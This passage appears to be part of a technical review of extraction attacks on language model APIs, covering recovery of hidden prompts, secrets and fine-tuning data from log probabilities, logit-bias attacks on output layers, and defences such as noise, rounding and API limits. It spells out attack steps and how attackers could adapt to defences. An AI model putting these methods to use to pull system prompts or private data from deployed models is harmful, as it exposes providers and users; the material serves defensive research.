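Changing an early word shifts the scores slightly, even when the word has no bearing on what comes next, because the hidden state depends on the whole context. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence could fall to zero, but many bits of the 16-bit probabilities still differed. KL divergence mostly reflects the most likely tokens, and the remaining differences were in the unlikely ones.

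They then trained T5, a small language model, to turn a full probability vector back into the prompt that produced it. From a single vector, it recovered 27% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 7B word for word, and 23% for the chat version. On code prompts, which were unlike most of its training data, it recovered 8% for the chat version. A similar model trained on sampled text instead of probabilities recovered none exactly.

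Morris and colleagues tried to defend against prompt recovery by changing the temperature, keeping only the K most likely tokens, or keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Each setting traded fidelity to the original model against protection. Recovery was best at a temperature of 1 and got worse as the temperature rose or fell. With either cut-off, recovery stayed poor until the kept tokens covered almost the whole distribution.

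The temperature result probably overstates how well the defence works, since the inverter seems to have been trained on unaltered probabilities. An attacker who knows the temperature can recover the original scores by multiplying every logprob by it and renormalising.

Short lists are also less safe than they look. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's weights to search for a prompt that would produce the observed outputs. The table gives the percentage of random prompts of up to three tokens that this method recovered exactly from TinyStories-33M, a very small model with a 50,257-token vocabulary.

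| Scores shown at each step | 1 output token | 5 output tokens | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All | 99.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

This attacker has the model's weights, and longer prompts are much harder to recover. In a separate test on the same model, recovery fell from 100% for three-token prompts to 14% for ten-token prompts. The figures are therefore weak evidence about long system prompts on commercial models, but they show that top-5 lists can reveal prompts over 25 steps even when the list from a single step hides most of them.

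Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to 0. The API would also have to refuse logit bias, because they had rebuilt the probabilities from the top token at temperature 0 by searching for the smallest logit bias that made each token rank first. Text alone can still reveal a very short prompt, as the first row of the table shows.

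### Noise over several steps

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* extends the attack from one generation step to many. On code prompts to Llama 2 Chat, the new method recovered 60% of prompts exactly using probabilities from 64 steps, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text. The new method recovered 3.2% of the same prompts with one step, 23% with 16 and 57% with 32. Models tend to echo their prompts as they answer, and some words of the prompt become recoverable only late in the answer.

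The researchers didn't test noise, but their result suggests that noise tuned to a single step is too weak when an attacker can combine many steps. Suppose an attacker is choosing between two equally likely prompts whose logit vectors are a distance d apart at every step, and the provider adds independent Gaussian noise with σ = 2d. With one step, the attacker can be right at most 60% of the time. Over 64 steps, the evidence adds up as if the distance were eight times larger, and the limit rises to 98%. The provider would need eight times as much noise to bring it back to 60%. Real steps aren't equally informative, so the true factor could be smaller or larger.

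Fixing the noise for each prompt doesn't stop an attacker from collecting more than one draw. Each generated token changes the context, and the new context gets a new draw of noise. An attacker can also get new draws by putting different questions after a hidden system prompt.

System prompts have some protection even without noise. On BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100, the same attack scored 79 on ordinary prompts but only 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples raised the second score from 11 to 16. The researchers suspect that chat training, which discourages models from repeating their instructions, explains most of the gap.

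Without noise, attackers who search for a hidden prompt can tell when they have found it, because its predicted scores match the observed ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a 2026 study of GPT-2 small, shows how clear this signal can be, although it uses internal activations instead of logprobs. Its running measure of mismatch separated exact recoveries from failures by about ten orders of magnitude. The study leaves noise defences to future work. With noisy logits, the mismatch would never reach zero. However, an attacker who had all 50,257 noisy logits and knew the noise variance σ² could still recognise the right prompt, because its average squared mismatch should lie within about 2% of σ². Five noisy logprobs would be far less conclusive.

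Defenders can also add noise inside the model. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, recover prompts from text alone, with access to the model's weights. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered the BLEU score of their recovered prompts only from 35 to 30. Adding Gaussian noise to part of the model's first layer was a better defence, but a setting they considered relatively balanced still lowered the model's own BLEU score on ordinary outputs by about 8%.

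### Changing one score to protect fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune a model on pairs of instructions and answers, which can be expensive to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study an attacker who knows some or all of an instruction and wants the answer from the training set. Asking the model directly rarely works perfectly, because one wrong token can send the rest of the answer in another direction. Their attack uses token probabilities to find those places:

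1. The attacker collects the model's most likely answer and flags tokens with a probability below a threshold, usually 0.8.
2. At each flagged place, the attacker forces the second most likely token and lets the model continue.
3. The attacker generates similar branches with an ordinary base model.
4. From the fine-tuned model's branches, the attacker keeps the one closest to the base model's answers and the one least like the other branches.

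The defence changes only the top token's logit. It draws a random target v between the threshold and 1, then raises the logit until the token's probability equals v. In the toy example with v = 0.9, the logit of Paris rises from 2 to about 3.5. Lyon and Rome keep their logits and share the remaining 10%. Paris was already the top token, so greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, still gives the same text.

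On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the defence left CodeLlama-7B's results under greedy decoding unchanged. Across most combinations of temperature and top-p, the score changed by at most 3%. But Li, Wu and colleagues report only this effect on usefulness, not the extraction rate with the defence in place.

Even a perfect version of this defence would remove only the advantage an attacker gains from the probabilities. With the full instruction, direct queries produced answers with BLEU scores of 65.1 on code and 39.0 on mathematics, compared with 67.6 and 44.5 for the attack that used probabilities.

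The provider must also know the attacker's threshold. Li, Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because the attack sends many queries with the same opening, an unusual pattern. But the attack worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. If the defence assumed 0.8 and drew v uniformly, an attacker using 0.9 would still flag about half of the altered tokens, although the flags would be random.

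They admit that an adaptive attacker could estimate the probabilities by counting sampled tokens across several accounts, though this works only if the provider still samples from the original scores. A cruder attack needs no probabilities because it forces an alternative at every position. For a typical code answer of 113 words, this requires over a hundred branches instead of at most ten.

### Random tokens against theft of decoding settings

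Some companies build products on other firms' models and spend money choosing the temperature and cut-offs. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), Naseh, Krishna and colleagues showed that customers can recover these settings if they can get the underlying model's original probabilities. Temperature is the simplest to recover. If Paris is 1 logit ahead of Lyon in the original model, but the sampled frequencies imply a gap of 1.25, the temperature is 1/1.25, or 0.8. About 10,000 queries gave an accurate estimate.

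Their defence replaces each generated token with a random one 10% of the time. They measured perplexity on 150 story prompts.

| Setting | True value | Estimate with defence | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.9 | 1.07 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.92 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.79 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 0.99 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
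| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.90 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Top-p | 0.7 | 0.79 | 16.2 | 17.2 |

Perplexity rose by at most 9%, and the estimates became clearly wrong. But they were all too high, most by about 0.1. An attacker who knew about the defence could subtract 0.11 from each estimate and be within about 0.06 of the truth in all six cases. A more careful attacker could work out how often random replacements appear and subtract them from the counts. Naseh and colleagues tested only the original attack, so the results in the table apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

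### Noise on the tokens that carry a secret

The PIN experiment in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* most directly compares targeted and general noise. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The attacker, who has the model's weights, inserts each candidate PIN into the same prompt and calculates how likely the model would be to write the observed list. The attacker adds up the log probabilities over about 20 lists and picks the PIN with the highest total. An approximate version of this search found 24 of 50 PINs exactly among 10,000 possibilities, even though the researchers had removed every list containing the PIN or a close variant.

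They then compared fresh Gaussian noise on the 22 number tokens with the same noise on the whole vocabulary. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and tested recovery only with the targeted noise.

| Measure | No noise | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINs recovered, noise on 22 number tokens | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Perplexity, noise on 22 number tokens | 8.30 | 8.80 | 10.27 |
| Perplexity, noise on all tokens | 8.30 | 19.3 | 252 |

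At σ = 2, targeted noise raised perplexity by 6%, while general noise more than doubled it. A large vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, and random noise greatly raises the scores of some of them. On average, noise with σ = 2 multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by e², or about 7, so the combined weight of the unlikely tokens grows sharply. Targeted noise affects only 22 tokens, so there is much less weight to inflate.

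The recovery figures are weaker evidence. The test without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy tests used 8-bit weights, so the change in precision may explain some of the difference in recovery. The researchers say the comparison doesn't establish that the defence works.

Their main experiment is a rough substitute for the missing baseline, because it used 8-bit weights without noise and recovered 48% of a different set of PINs. At that rate, there would be about a 13% chance of recovering at most one PIN out of six, and about a 2% chance of recovering none. Noise with σ = 4 therefore probably helped, but the evidence that σ = 2 helped is much weaker.

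A stronger attack was also possible. The attacker knew σ but scored the candidates with the noise-free model, when it could have averaged the predictions over many simulated draws of noise. More lists would help the attacker too, since fresh noise obscures the PIN's influence without removing it.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text also understates the harm to people who need exact numbers. Targeted noise that does little harm to an essay could put wrong figures in an invoice. If the correct digit has a logit 4 higher than a wrong one, noise with σ = 2 reverses their order about 8% of the time, and noise with σ = 4 about 24%.

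### What a provider must know to target noise

The researchers could choose those 22 tokens only because they knew that the secret was a number and that it would leak through numbers. There is no similarly short list of tokens for a password made of letters or a confidential instruction in ordinary prose.

The provider must also know which outputs the attacker can see. The PIN attack read only the generated text. If the API also returned exact logprobs for other tokens, noise on the number tokens would no longer be enough, because an attacker can work out the remaining logits from about h exact ones. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* already relies on this in its multi-step attack on prompts, which uses a random set of h + 100 tokens, and nearly any such set will do. To leave fewer than h exact scores in Llama 2 7B, with 32,000 tokens and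 h = 4,096, a provider would have to add noise to at least 27,905 of them, or 87% of the vocabulary.

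## What do honest users lose when log probabilities are perturbed?

Noise on that much of the vocabulary also affects customers who aren't attempting extraction. Their loss depends on whether they use the generated text or the log probabilities.

Report-only noise doesn't change the text, so someone who chats with a model or uses it to write code loses nothing. It harms only customers whose software reads the logprobs. Decoding noise can change the text, so it can affect everyone. If the API reports the altered probabilities, they correctly describe how it picks the next token, but a customer who wants the original model's probabilities still gets the wrong numbers.

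### From σ to wrong probabilities

Logprobs are natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 between two tokens (1 nat) means one is e (about 2.72) times as likely as the other. Adding ε to a logprob multiplies the probability by e^ε. With Gaussian noise this factor averages e^(σ²/2), which is more than 1 because an upward error raises a probability by more than an equal downward error lowers it. The table shows this and three other simple losses for users when a provider adds independent noise directly to each logprob.

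| Effect of the noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average factor on a token's probability | 1.005 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Chance that two tokens 2 nats apart swap order | almost 0 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Standard deviation added to the sum of 100 logprobs | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Standard deviation added to their average | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 100, so the same noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on the calculation. If a customer ranks two 100-token translations by their total logprobs and the totals differ by 2 nats, noise with σ = 0.1 on each token's logprob accumulates in both totals and reverses the ranking about 8% of the time.

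Adding noise directly to the log probabilities can also produce impossible values. With σ = 1, a token whose true probability is 0.9 would appear to have a probability above 1 about 46% of the time. The provider can avoid this by adding the noise to the logits and applying softmax again. Tokens with probabilities near 1 then hardly change, but the log probabilities of the text fall by up to σ²/2 per token on average.

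Renormalised noise biases perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average logprob. With direct noise and σ = 1, the perplexity of a 100-token text is typically off by about 10%, and that of a 10,000-token text by about 1%. With renormalised noise at the same σ, perplexity can be up to 65% too high, however long the text is. The bias is larger where the model is less certain, so it doesn't fully cancel when a customer compares two texts.

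### Confidence estimates and thresholds

Many applications use token probabilities to decide whether to trust an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that studies calculate confidence in different ways. Some use the probability of the answer itself, some ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True", and some average the logprobs of a chain of reasoning. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise in the score to a tenth of what it would be with a single token.

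*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods for five open models on three sets of maths problems. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Averaging over the whole response gave a lower error than using the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, the error was 5.3% with the whole response and 16.6% with the answer tokens. The signal came from small differences that built up over the response, as average probabilities tended to rise in correct answers and fall in wrong ones. Noise with σ = 0.1 would barely disturb such an average, but σ = 1 might hide the differences.

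Customers lose little from noise when the scores they rely on were already a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. On the hardest problems, Qwen3-8B-Thinking was right 81% of the time with a calibration error of 19% on the answer tokens, so it must have been almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds that on scientific questions, too, one token often gets nearly all the probability whether or not the answer is correct.

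Noise is more likely to change the decisions of a classifier with a cut-off. An insurer might approve a claim automatically when "yes" has a probability of at least 90% against "no", and send the rest to a person. With independent noise on both log probabilities, a claim with a true probability of 95% would fall below the cut-off about 4% of the time at σ = 0.3 and 30% of the time at σ = 1.

When a label has several tokens, noise enters its score at each step. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) scores the label "card_in_transit" by multiplying the probabilities of "card", "in" and "transit", each given the tokens before it. Only the first two steps in that example involve a choice, so the score would contain two errors, compared with one for a one-token label.

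Customers can correct part of the damage by recalibrating, which means fitting a curve from reported scores to observed accuracy. Suppose that in a yes/no task the true log-odds, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Independent noise with σ = 1 on each logit adds a variance of 2 to the original 4, so the best estimate of the true log-odds is two thirds of the reported value. After averaging over the remaining uncertainty, a reported 95% corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Recalibration makes the scores accurate on average, but customers still can't distinguish a true 95% from an 85% that noise has raised to 95%.

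The correction also has to match the noise. Ma and colleagues tested models without deliberate noise and found that about 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement. But a curve fitted to one model raised another model's calibration error by 46 percentage points on the same maths problems. A provider that changed σ without notice could likewise make a customer's correction out of date.

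### Model judges and reranking

Companies often use one language model to grade the answers of another. The simplest method takes the grade with the highest probability. Another method averages all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

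The next table shows their results on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The judges graded each answer from 1 to 9 without writing out their reasoning.

| Judge | Accuracy, most likely grade | Accuracy, weighted score | Pairs tied on the most likely grade | Ties that the weighted score broke correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

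Because a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking the ties gained GPT-4o 17% × (72% − 50%), or 3.7 points, nearly all of its 4-point improvement. The same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points for Llama. Weighted scores help mainly when two answers have the same top grade and differ only in their less likely grades.

Noise can easily obscure those small differences. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another 70% and 30%. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the first has the higher average, 7.4 against 7.3. Independent noise on each log probability would reverse that order 1.4% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 41% of the time at σ = 1, close to the 50% expected by chance.

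Search systems have a similar need. A reranker takes the documents that a fast search has found and puts the most relevant first. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked the open model FLAN-UL2 to label documents by relevance. On one collection it gave the lowest label to 4,793 of 5,000 documents, so the labels alone left nearly everything tied. Ranking by the likelihood of each label worked much better. A defence that preserved only the top answer would leave the labels intact but damage the likelihoods needed for ranking.

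*When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) also reports better results from comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" than from asking a model for a number from 0 to 10. If independent noise were added to both logits, two documents with true scores of 90% and 80% would swap ranks 34% of the time at σ = 1, but almost never at σ = 0.1.

Random token subsets cause a different failure: they can leave out the tokens an application needs. *ReGround* (2026) ranks evidence for reviewers' comments by the logprobs of the tokens "A" and "B". If either is missing from the list, it falls back on the logprob of the token the model wrote. A uniform random subset of 20 tokens would almost never include both, so *ReGround* would almost always use the fallback, which works only if the API still reports the chosen token's logprob.

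A search system can also use calibrated scores to set how many documents it keeps. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for relevance levels instead of token logprobs. They corrected its overconfidence, then used the probabilities to choose the cut-off expected to work best for each query. They measured the results with F1, which combines completeness and precision. Their method scored 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always keeping ten documents.

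In their tests, repeating the same request already changed Jev's probabilities by 0.010 on average, while noise with σ = 0.1 would change a yes/no score near one half by about 0.028 on average. Jev's rounding to two decimals also left many documents tied, and how those ties were broken determined whether finer relevance labels seemed to help or hurt.

### Detecting unannounced model changes

Customers usually can't see when a provider alters a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting such changes as a statistical test with two kinds of error, false alarms and missed changes. Adding noise to log probabilities makes it harder to keep both errors rare without sending more queries.

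Chauvin and colleagues built a test that uses logprobs to detect changes to a model. They send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average logprobs from two periods. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the output text. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed the details of a change.

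Fresh noise would make this test take more queries but would not prevent it. A customer would need 10,000 queries to average noise with σ = 1 down to 0.01 nats, which would cost about 16 cents at the same price. However, thousands of identical prompts look exactly like an averaging attack, so a provider might flag a customer who was only running the test.

The effect of prompt-fixed noise depends on its seed. If the provider computes the noise from the prompt text, the prompt "x" always gets the same noise, which cancels when the customer compares logprobs from two dates. If the provider computes it from the hidden state, even a tiny model update produces unrelated noise, so the customer can tell that something changed but not how much. Replacing the secret key would also produce unrelated noise, even if the model stayed the same. At σ = 1, the new key would shift each logprob by about 1.1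 nats on average, above the minimum of 1.0 that Chauvin and colleagues set for reporting a change.

Finlayson and colleagues described a more detailed audit based on the model's output space, the low-dimensional space that an extractor looks for. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A change to the whole space suggests full fine-tuning. An auditor could also check whether a company was secretly selling access to an open model in breach of the model's licence.

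Noise strong enough to hide the output space from an extractor would also hide it from an auditor who had to learn it from the API. An auditor with an open model's weights is better off because they already know its space. For a model the size of Mistral-7B, with logits and noise both of variance 1, a full response would have about twice as much variance outside an unrelated model's space as outside the correct one, which is easy to detect. But if a small update moved only 1% of the logits' variance out of the space, the auditor couldn't reliably detect it from one response. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside checks build trust and that their benefits outweighed the harm to providers, so losing these audits is a drawback of noise.

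### Getting the same answer twice

Customers who need repeatable results usually set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its top token. Fresh decoding noise can change which token is on top, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the top token is 4 nats ahead of the runner-up at every step and σ = 1, the two swap 0.2% of the time. About 21% of 100-token answers would then contain at least one swap, and the text after a swap can differ too. Noise computed from the prompt and the text so far avoids this problem, and Boyle and colleagues give reproducibility as one reason to prefer prompt-fixed noise.

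Even without added noise, rounding errors make it difficult to reproduce a model's output exactly. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, studied how these errors change answers to medical exam questions. Small errors had almost no effect, but the share of changed answers rose sharply once the errors passed a certain level. Even 1% of the squared error from ordinary 16-bit arithmetic was above that level. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such errors made accuracy vary more on harder programming problems.

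A provider can reduce the rounding errors with 32-bit arithmetic, but Zhu and colleagues found that this slowed text generation by a factor of up to 13. They developed a faster method that increased the time per token by 70% to 120%. Adding fresh decoding noise would waste much of that effort.

### Why standard tests can miss the damage

A multiple-choice benchmark measures only whether the correct option gets the highest probability, so multiplying every logit by 100 would leave accuracy unchanged but push most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

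*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) comes close to this experiment. It describes a defence for image classifiers that multiplies all the logits by one random factor per query, which never changes the top answer. The defence is meant to stop attackers from using the scores to find images that fool the classifier, not to prevent extraction. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the scores probably lost nearly all their value as a measure of confidence. The calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.5%, and because the classifier was right 95.5% of the time, reporting 100% confidence in every answer would also have given an error of 4.5%.

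Another defence in the same study left the calibration error at about 2.6% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, so both need to be measured.

Perplexity has a similar limitation when researchers calculate it with a separate model, as Boyle and colleagues did. It then measures how natural the text is, but not whether a customer could calculate perplexity from the reported logprobs. In their tests, softplus alone left the benchmark score unchanged but moved an average of 48% of the probability to different tokens. They deserve credit for publishing the second figure, since accuracy and perplexity would not have revealed the problem.

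No study of a defence against extraction appears to have measured its effect on weighted judge scores, reranking, cut-offs, the detection of model changes, perplexity calculated from noisy logprobs, or how often temperature-0 text stays the same. The calculations above suggest that σ = 0.1 would be tolerable for most uses of single scores and σ = 1 would not, but they rely on simple examples and assume independent noise.

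### Customers flagged by mistake

Adding noise only for suspicious accounts spares most customers, but the harm falls on the honest ones the detector wrongly flags. Wang and colleagues point out in their discussion of Caliber that a provider can flag accounts more readily when the penalty is noise instead of a ban. Each mistake is then less harmful, but there are probably more of them.

Even an accurate detector could flag far more honest customers than extractors, because extractors are rare. If 100 of a million accounts belong to extractors, a detector that flags 99% of those accounts and 1% of the rest would flag 99 extractors and about 10,000 honest customers.

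Perturbation also harms some users more than others. Someone who reads only the top answer is unaffected until that answer changes, while someone who uses the full scores gets wrong values at much milder settings. Answers change most often on questions where the model is least certain. When Caliber reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice exam to 75% of its original level, it changed 39.1% of all answers but 59.8% of those in the fifth of questions where the model's top two options were closest. A careful customer would most want a reliable confidence score on these questions.

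Wang and colleagues recommend that providers check whether the detector treats some groups unfairly, keep the noise out of safety-critical services, and offer appeals to customers who depend on full scores. But customers can appeal only if they know something is wrong. A banned customer finds out at once, while one who receives subtly altered scores may spend weeks looking for the fault in their own software.

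## Do simpler API limits work better than randomness?

A provider can openly remove or restrict a feature instead of silently altering scores. The customer then gets an error message rather than a wrong number, and can look for another method or provider. Carlini and colleagues discuss several such limits, most of which involve logit bias because the cheap attacks of 2024 depended on it.

### Withholding log probabilities while logit bias remains

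An API that returns only text can still reveal the model's scores if customers can set a logit bias and a temperature of 0. In the toy example, Paris scores 2 higher than Rome, so the answer stays Paris until the bias on Rome exceeds 2. An attacker can find this gap by trying a bias of 5 (the answer is Rome), 2.5 (Rome), 1.25 (Paris) and so on, halving the range each time.

Testing one token at a time is slow, so Carlini and colleagues biased up to 300 tokens in each query. The returned token must have a biased logit at least as high as all the others, so each answer constrains the logits of all the biased tokens. Their best method chooses the biases so that every token has a similar chance of being returned, which makes each answer as informative as possible.

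The first four columns of the table give their results. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding a hidden dimension of 4,096, assuming 4,100 logits for each of 4,100 prompts and the earlier price of $5 per million queries.

| API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Cost to find h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | four tokens against a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 | $21 |
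| Top-5 logprobs | equations for all five tokens | 11.5 | 0.64 | $54 |
| Top logprob only | change in the top token's logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | $84 |
| Text only | one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | $840 |
| Text only | many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 | $450 |
| Text only | many tokens, equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 | $310 |

Withholding logprobs multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by about 15. It also reduces precision, but this hardly matters for finding the model's width. Even 6.1 bits of precision leaves an error of only about 0.015, and in Boyle and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, the singular values still dropped sharply under noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

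Carlini and colleagues also calculated how far the text-only attack could improve. An answer that could be any of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits. If logits span a range of 100, finding one to 18 binary places takes 24.6 bits, or 3.0 queries, so their attack's 3.7 queries per logit is close to the limit. The calculation assumes that a logit is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, but real logits cluster, so a better attack might need fewer queries.

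Adding noise only to the reported scores would not affect the text-only attack, because the attacker never sees those scores. Noise that is fixed for each prompt and added to the logits used for decoding would affect it, because the attacker would measure the altered logits.

A provider could also forbid low temperatures and rely on the randomness of ordinary sampling. The attacker would then have to bias tokens until they were about equally common and count how often each appeared. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 400 samples per logit, roughly 100 times as many as the best text-only attack needs. An attacker who accepted an error of 0.25 would need only 16 samples per logit, but would have to measure more logits. Customers could no longer get repeatable answers, though the model's probabilities would stay correct.

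### Returning fewer or rounder numbers

Returning only the top token's logprob does little to prevent extraction if attackers can use logit bias to change which token is top, as the table shows. Without logit bias, the limit is much stronger because each prompt reveals only one score, however many times the attacker repeats it. This requires the provider to return the logprob of the most likely token rather than the sampled token, which changes from one repeat to the next. Ellis and colleagues used sampled tokens to estimate models' widths. The limit would also remove scores that customers need to compare "yes" with "no" or average over several possible grades.

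Rounding keeps more of the list. If an API rounds logprobs to the nearest 0.1, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.03, which would be too small to bother most customers or to hide the output layer. To match the noise of 0.5 that hid Mistral-7B's width, the API would have to round in steps of about 1.7, which could make two tokens look equally likely when one is five times as likely as the other.

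Like prompt-fixed noise, rounding gives the same error each time a prompt repeats, so averaging doesn't remove it. An attacker can remove it with logit bias instead. In the toy example, Rome's logprob is −2.408, which the API would round to −2.4. If the attacker slowly raises the bias on Rome, the reported value changes to −2.3 when the bias reaches about 0.0635, and the attacker can then calculate that Rome's original probability was 0.0900. Each extra binary digit of accuracy takes about one more query.

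### Restricting logit bias

Removing logit bias altogether blocks every attack in the table. Without it, Ellis and colleagues rarely found a model's exact width, even with very large budgets. But customers use logit bias to force answers into a required format, and researchers have used it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, a list of tokens that the model may not produce. This would stop their attack, but a careless version would allow another. Suppose the toy API shows the top two logprobs, and the first query returns Paris at −0.41 and Lyon at −1.41. If the attacker then blocks Paris, the API returns Lyon at −0.31 and Rome at −1.31, so Rome's logit is 1 below Lyon's. With top-20 lists, an attacker who kept one token in common between successive lists could cover a vocabulary of 32,000 in about 1,700 queries per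 prompt.

To prevent this, the provider could cap the length of the block-list and calculate the reported logprobs before applying the list. The cap matters even if the API returns only text, because at temperature 0 an attacker can block each top token in turn to learn the order of the tokens, which is enough to recover the output layer approximately.

A milder limit is to refuse any request that uses logit bias and logprobs together. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining another pair of features but kept each one on its own. Together, those features had returned the logprobs of every token in a customer's prompt, so one long prompt produced many lists of scores. Blocking logit bias with logprobs would leave an attacker with the text-only methods, which raises the cost in the example from $21 to $310. It would barely affect honest customers unless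 they need both features in the same request.

Carlini and colleagues also consider limiting how many logit-bias queries a customer can make for each prompt. If each query reveals at most five logits, a limit of 819 queries keeps the total below 4,096, too few to reveal a width of 4,096 or more. The provider has to choose the limit without reference to the model's real width, since customers could otherwise infer the width from the limit. It also has to remember every prompt and count queries across all accounts. Without a shared count, two accounts using the simplest method, which reveals four logits per query, could make 819 queries each and get about 6,550 logits for the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues warn that counting everyone's queries together creates serious privacy risks.

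An attacker can also get around a limit on the number of queries by biasing the model so strongly towards one token that it writes that token repeatedly. Each repetition lengthens the context and so acts as a new prompt with its own list of logprobs. A single request for 100 tokens then reveals four logits for each of 100 prompts, so the limit would have to count every generated position separately.

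Even a limit that worked across all accounts might only slow the attack, because the pair method described earlier needs far fewer than h scores per prompt.

### Changing the output layer

The provider can instead change the model and leave the API alone. Carlini and colleagues describe splitting the output layer into two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix turns the h numbers of the hidden state into t numbers, and the second turns those into V logits. If t is larger than V, the logits no longer lie in a smaller flat subspace, so the attack can't find h by counting dimensions.

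The drawback is that the second matrix has more than V² weights. That is over a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000, compared with 131 million in Mistral-7B's whole output layer, and over 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000.

A value of t between h and V would need fewer weights. With h = 4,096 and t = 8,192, the two matrices would have about 296 million weights, and the attack would probably return 8,192 instead of 4,096. However, it would still recover the second matrix up to a change of basis, and the provider would have to train the new layers.

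Carlini and colleagues added false dimensions to GPT-2 Small. This needs no retraining and makes the output layer only a third larger, but the false dimensions are a form of noise that stays the same for a given prompt.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

After the disclosure in 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, and developers noticed at once. A post in *Logit_bias does not work now* dates the change to 3 March and reports that the bias still influenced the text but no longer changed the logprobs. Another post, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reports that customers could now see 20 logprobs instead of 5.

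This is a better compromise than forbidding the combination, because customers keep both features and get longer lists. It also has to cover the sampled token, because a customer who could force any token into the text and see its unbiased logprob would learn one accurate logit per query. The text-only attack is still possible on any model that accepts both logit bias and a temperature of 0.

By late 2026, OpenAI's most capable models returned no logprobs. According to the 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from requests to the rest of the GPT-6 family unless they switch reasoning off, which only some models allow.

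| Model | Reasoning can be off | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | apparently, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | yes |
| Gemini 3 series | | no |

OpenAI's guide implies but doesn't state that the last three GPT-6 models return logprobs. Where a model does support them, OpenAI sets the maximum at 20. According to its help page, *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API*, OpenAI offers logit bias on supported models. Neither the help page nor the API reference makes clear whether the bias changes the reported logprobs, so the best evidence on this is still from 2024.

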